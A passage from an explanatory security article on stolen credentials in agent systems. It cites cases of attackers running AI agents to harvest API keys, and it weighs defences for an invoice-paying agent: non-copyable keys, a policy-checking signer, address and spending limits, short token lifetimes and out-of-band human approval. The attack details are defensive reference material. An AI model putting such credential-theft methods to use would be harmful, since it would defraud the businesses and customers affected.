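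Google investigated an attacker who planned, built and ran a campaign in under six hours and collected thousands of credentials. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google separately found a server holding more than 23,800 stolen secrets. In another Google case, described in Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), attackers went from one compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes.

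From 3 October to 5 November, agents stole keys for AI models from exposed applications and used them to run the models that searched for more keys, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Amazon learned of the campaign from records the agents sent to its decoy servers, and it warns that not every target listed in them was necessarily breached. On another decoy, an attacker tested planted credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that Amazon has only moderate confidence that this attacker was an autonomous agent.

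All of this is much faster than the two days assumed above, and many owners take far longer to replace leaked credentials. Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked Amazon keys in August 2026 and found that 88% still worked. The live keys with a known creation date had a median age of about five years, according to IT Pro's *Researchers warn thousands of active AWS access keys are publicly exposed* (2026). Owners don't always replace credentials even when they know about a theft. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that attackers apparently reused secrets stolen from Microsoft in May 2026 to compromise 73 of its code repositories, because nobody had changed them.

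Revoking the stolen credential may also not be enough, because the thief may have used it to create other ways in. In October, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state used credentials belonging to ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other firms' IT systems. The group's AI agents signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes with four of these credentials. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the intruders also planted new secrets that expire in 2028. After a theft, the invoice agent's vendor should look for keys, accounts and approvals created under the agent's identity while the thief was using it.

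The attackers' speed makes them easier to detect, provided someone monitors the number of requests. ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests and rapid retries, which stand out in logs, and it doesn't try to hide them by default. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has observed the same of such tools in general, but expects future ones may be quieter. In a case Cloudflare investigated, attackers with a stolen token made about 400 requests for copies of databases in one hour, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. The token had no rate limit and worked from any address.

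### Keys that nobody can copy

Keeping the key inside protected hardware or a separate key service prevents the second loss in the table. An intruder can still use the key while she has access to the harness, but she has no copy to use after the vendor removes her. Signatures she stockpiled are also useless if the payment service requires each signature to include a nonce the service issued.

If the key service signs anything the harness submits, an attacker can use it as a signing oracle for as long as she has access to the harness. According to trackr.live, the service will sign her messages and record each one, which gives investigators a better log but does not prevent the fraud.

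The remedy is again a signer that checks each payment first. The harness has to send it the whole payment instead of a hash, because a hash reveals neither the payee nor the amount. The signer would refuse the payment unless all of these hold:

- The account is on the approved list.
- The amount is at most €2,000.
- The day's total stays below €10,000.
- Nobody has used the payment reference before.

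An intruder in the harness then couldn't send money to account 77, however many signatures she requested. The signer has to keep its own copies of the list and the running total, since she could falsify the harness's copies. She could still steal up to €10,000 a day through an approved supplier who cooperates with her. The agent also can't pay anything while the signer is down.

Issuers can protect their keys in the same way. The authorization server's signer could check the subject, audience and lifetime of every token, and sign only tokens that match a recorded approval. An intruder who took over the rest of the server then couldn't issue a token for a customer who had never approved the agent. This works only if the intruder can't add approvals to the record.

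### Limits on address and spending

An address limit needs no cryptography, and at Okta it stopped a token that had worked elsewhere. But CyberScoop reports that setting one up for programs' requests often takes manual work and cooperation from every vendor involved, and Okta notes that many online services don't offer the option. If the invoice agent's vendor runs on a large cloud platform, its outgoing address may change or be shared by many customers. The vendor would then have to pay for a fixed address and tell the payment service whenever it changed.

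The limit fails if the attacker can send requests from a legitimate address. In the six-hour campaign, the attacker ran the agents from inside a victim's cloud system, so their requests came from legitimate addresses. An intruder in the invoice agent's harness has the same advantage.

Spending limits work regardless of where a request comes from. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* describes a small team that normally spent $180 a month on Google's Gemini models but was charged $82,000 for 48 hours of use after its key was stolen. If the thief spent at an even rate, a cap at ten times the normal monthly bill would have cut off the key after about an hour. Truffle Security found that 90.5% of the accounts with leaked Amazon keys didn't have even a budget alarm.

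A spending cap stops a stolen key even when nobody is available to respond to an alarm, such as at three o'clock on a Sunday morning. But a cap can block legitimate work, for example when the invoice agent has to pay a quarter's bills in one day. Neither a spending alarm nor a cap would have helped Cloudflare in 2025, because exporting its support tickets cost almost nothing. The equivalent limit for data is on the number of records an agent may read in an hour.

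### Short lifetimes

A token that lasts 15 minutes is much safer than one that lasts a year, because it will usually have expired by the time someone finds it in an old log or a public code repository, where many of the leaked keys above came from.

Fifteen minutes is a long time for a thief to hold a token stolen directly from a running system. The attacker in Microsoft's fastest case needed five minutes, and Cloudflare's tickets were stolen in less than four. Cutting the lifetime to one minute would make the harness contact the authorization server every minute and still leave time for a fraudulent payment, which takes less than a second.

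Short-lived access tokens have to be renewed, and in OAuth this is often done with a refresh token, which can last for months. The Drift attacker stole refresh tokens too, so access tokens that expired after an hour would not have ended the theft. The vendor should protect the renewal credential at least as carefully as the access token, ideally by tying it to a key that nobody can copy.

### Fresh approval for payments

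If the payment service asks Maria before it pays, a thief with valid credentials still needs her consent. The request has to reach her by a route the attacker doesn't control. For instance, the service could contact an app on her phone that displays the payee, the account and the amount, and signs a hash of exactly that payment. The harness never handles her answer, so an intruder there can't forge it or use it for a different payment.

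The route also has to be independent of the issuer. If the authorization server collects Maria's consent and records it in a token, a thief with that server's key can forge a token showing that she agreed. The payment service should verify her phone's signature itself, using a public key it registered when the customer opened the account.

Too many approval prompts can lead developers to leak credentials. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* describes developers who stopped reading the commands that Claude Code, a programming agent, asked them to approve. Many chose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saved each approved command in a settings file, along with any password it contained. The security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files.

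Maria would probably stop reading too if she had to approve all 30 weekly bills. But if the payment service asks her only about new payees, changed bank details and unusually large amounts, a thief can still send small payments to approved suppliers, up to the daily cap.

An attacker can also talk a person into approving. Before the Drift theft, callers who claimed to be IT support persuaded employees at several companies to authorise a malicious application for Salesforce. Google's security firm Mandiant advises people who get such calls to hang up and ring back on a number they already know, The Hacker News reports. Maria should do the same when supplier 12 appears to have a new bank account, because her approval adds little protection if she checks the account number against the same forged invoice that the agent read.
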